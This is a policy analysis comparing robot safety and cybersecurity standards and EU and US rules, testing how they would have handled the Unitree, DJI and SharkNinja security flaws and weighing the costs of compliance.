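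### Robots that are not safe when they stop

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation around it. The new edition requires companies to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety, a danger Quarta and colleagues demonstrated on an ABB arm in 2017. It contains little about privacy, so a robot that secretly sent video to its maker could still comply if it moved safely. ISO does not certify robots, but a maker can declare that its robot meets the standard or pay a testing firm to check.

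Because a humanoid can fall when its motors stop, ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. No finished version appears to be available yet, so for now makers must justify their own choice of whether a robot should sit down, stand still or cut power in an emergency. The lack of a standard also affects security, because the draft of EN 50742 requires a machine to enter a safe state when it detects tampering with its safety controls, and a humanoid halfway down a staircase may have no safe state to enter.

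### Certificates and the US label

IEC 62443 has requirements for products as well as for the network zones that isolate them. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops software, and part 4-2 covers what a component must be able to do. A certificate for part 4-1 shows that the maker has procedures for preventing and handling flaws, but not that a particular robot passed a test. Part 4-2 has four security levels, ranging from level 1 for casual or accidental misuse to level 4 for attackers with extensive skills and resources. A buyer should check which part, level, product and software version a certificate names, since certifying a controller does not certify the whole robot.

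The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer products that the FCC created in 2024. An approved laboratory is meant to test each product, and a QR code on the label links to details such as how long the maker will provide updates. The programme stalled after the FCC investigated the Chinese connections of its lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, which withdrew in December 2025. Under a June 2025 executive order, such products supplied to the federal government should carry the mark from January 4, 2027, but no robot appears to carry it yet. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List is ineligible, which rules out most new foreign-made mobile robots even if they pass every test.

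### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Must remote access be disclosed? | Can the owner switch it off? | Are updates authenticated? | Is the maker's server examined? | Does an outside body test? | Is the product rechecked after updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio rules with EN 18031 | Services the robot offers on a network, yes; outgoing connections, not clearly | Optional services only | Yes | No | Only if the maker does not fully apply the standard or uses a restricted option | No fixed check |
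| Cyber Resilience Act | No full list of connections | Automatic security updates, yes; other access, not necessarily | Yes | Yes, by the maker, if a function depends on it | Not for most robots | By the maker, after a substantial modification |
| Machinery Regulation | Software needed for safety, yes; connections, no | No general right | Safety software must resist tampering | No | Only for some listed machines | The machine logs changes; a planned update may need no new assessment |
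| ISO 10218:2025 | Not specifically | Not specifically | Only where safety requires it | No | Optional | Maker or installer reviews changes that affect safety |
| IEC 62443 product certificate | In guidance for the customer | Unneeded services, yes | At level 2 and above | Only if the certificate covers it | Yes | Depends on the certificate |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Sensors and telemetry, yes; connections, not fully | No general right, but unused interfaces must be off | Yes | No | Optional | No fixed check |
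| US Cyber Trust Mark, as planned | No full list of connections | Not specifically | Yes | Yes, if the product depends on it | Yes | Not settled |

None of these schemes guarantees owners a complete list of a robot's connections or a way to switch each one off. None requires the maker to tell the buyer who can send an update, although applicants for the FCC's Conditional Approval must tell the US government who is responsible for updates. The schemes have much stronger rules on authentication, but authentication does not limit the maker's own updates.

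The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act handle changes to a robot poorly. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan. New AI weights that the maker had planned to send might therefore not count, even if they changed how close the robot walks to people. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition is broader, but it concerns cybersecurity, and the maker initially decides whether an update meets it.

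### How the rules would have handled three known failures

An undisclosed tunnel like the one in Unitree's Go1 could get past most of these rules. EN 18031 requires a list of the services a robot offers on a network, but the Go1's tunnel client connected out to an external service. The web interface with no login and the shared factory password, which made the tunnel so dangerous, would more likely have failed the standard. The password would also have failed ETSI EN 303 645.

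The Cyber Resilience Act applies more directly to the tunnel. It would have required Unitree to list the CloudSail client in its software bill of materials, check that the client was secure and include this extra way into the robot in its risk assessment. Under the draft guidance, CloudSail's servers would probably not have counted as part of the robot, because CloudSail was an existing commercial service that Unitree had not specially commissioned. Unitree could also have kept the bill of materials from buyers, because the Act requires makers to show it only to authorities that request it. If the company had regarded the tunnel as a legitimate feature, it might have declared the robot compliant, and owners would still not have known about the tunnel. The Machinery Regulation would have required Unitree to stop an intruder from moving the legs dangerously, but not from watching through the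 cameras.

EN 18031 and ETSI EN 303 645 do not cover server permissions as broad as those at DJI and SharkNinja, since a laboratory could test a vacuum thoroughly without requesting another customer's data from the server. The Cyber Resilience Act should cover this failure where the maker developed the server software. SharkNinja's case is less clear because it relied on a standard Amazon service, though it was responsible for the permissions it gave its vacuums. The Act could also have required the vacuums to verify commands themselves, which would have stopped a stranger from controlling them but not from reading data already on the server. The planned US label would also cover the server. The Machinery Regulation would not help, because it excludes most household vacuums and does not cover floor plans.

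The existing rules deal best with flaws like UniPwn, where every unit shares the same setup secret. Both EN 18031 and ETSI EN 303 645 generally require each device to have a different secret. EN 18031 makes an exception for keys used only to establish initial trust under controlled conditions, but Unitree's robots accepted setup messages from anyone in Bluetooth range, long after setup. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to prevent unauthorised access would also apply. The Machinery Regulation would apply if the takeover could cause dangerous movement, which is also the question to ask about an industrial robot under ISO 10218.

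Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn in September 2025, seven weeks after the radio rules began to apply. A robot that reached the EU market during those weeks with the shared key would have had difficulty complying, yet no authority appears to have acted publicly against Unitree over it. Giving each robot a unique key would not have been enough, because Unitree's server unlocked the keys on Laflamme's G1 EDU for strangers. That robot could still have passed a test of its keys.

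### Self-declaration or an outside test

Self-declaration has practical advantages. The maker has the source code, the server's permissions and the engineers who wrote them. It can also repeat a test after every update, which an outside laboratory would do more slowly and at much greater expense. A false declaration can bring a fine under the Cyber Resilience Act of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

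These advantages matter much less when the maker's own access is the problem. A company is poorly placed to judge whether its support tunnel is excessive, because its engineers find the tunnel useful. It can also overlook a missing ownership check by mistake. It will then not list the missing check as a risk, and an assessor who reads only the company's documents will not find it.

The Commission's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act listed robot controllers among the products that would always need outside assessment. The final Act left them out, so most robots fall into the category that makers can assess themselves. Toys that talk or film are in a stricter category, and their makers can self-assess only if they fully apply a suitable standard. ETSI published draft standards for 17 product categories in August 2026, including connected toys and smart home devices, and final versions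 were due by December, according to SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward*.

An outside test can miss problems beyond its scope, and the Roomba test that Mozilla commissioned did not cover iRobot's contractors. In the most useful outside assessment of a connected robot, testers would try, with the maker's permission, to read another customer's data on the maker's server. They would also compare the connections the robot actually makes with those on a signed list. The maker could remain responsible for routine updates, and an outside body could test the robot again when it gets a new AI model or remote function.

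### Cost and secrecy

Makers' main objection is that they will have to do similar work twice in less than 11 months, first for the Machinery Regulation and then for the Cyber Resilience Act. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry associations estimated the cost at more than €1 million per platform architecture, the design that a group of products shares.

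The associations' figures add up to €1.33 million. About 90% of that, €1.2 million, is for six full-time staff to spend two years revising the product. The rest covers mapping the standards, training, and gap and risk analysis. A company that sold 10,000 robots on one platform would pay about €133 per robot, but one that sold 100 would pay €13,300. The cost is therefore a serious problem for small makers of specialised machines, but much less so for a large vacuum company. The associations also estimated a cost of €5 million for certain manufacturers, which is harder to assess because the two amounts they itemised total only €550,000.

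These are the industry's own estimates, and they do not separate the cost of duplicated work from the cost of making a product secure. Postponing one deadline would reduce only the duplicated work. Under the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, cost alone does not justify leaving a serious risk untreated.

The complaint about missing standards is stronger. Makers cannot easily design to EN 50742 until they know its final text, and some machines must be assessed by a notified body if no recognised standard exists. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) proposed linking the Cyber Resilience Act's dates to the availability of standards and allowing self-assessment in the meantime. That would help careful companies but also extend the period in which nobody outside the maker checks the product.

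The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed delaying the Machinery Regulation's requirements. It argued that the dangers of remote access had been known since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had not yet prepared would not do so with more time. The second point is too sweeping, because some small companies were probably waiting for the standard. But the Regulation dates from 2023, and any delay would leave workers exposed to the risk.

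Makers also worry about disclosing confidential designs. When the Commission's machinery group discussed a digital product passport, a QR code that leads to information about a product, participants worried that it would expose sensitive project data if it ever included technical files. A complete technical file could help a competitor and perhaps an intruder, which is a reason to limit who sees it. Notified bodies already have to keep such information confidential. But confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold a list of the servers a robot contacts, because a competitor could compile much of it by buying one robot and recording its traffic.
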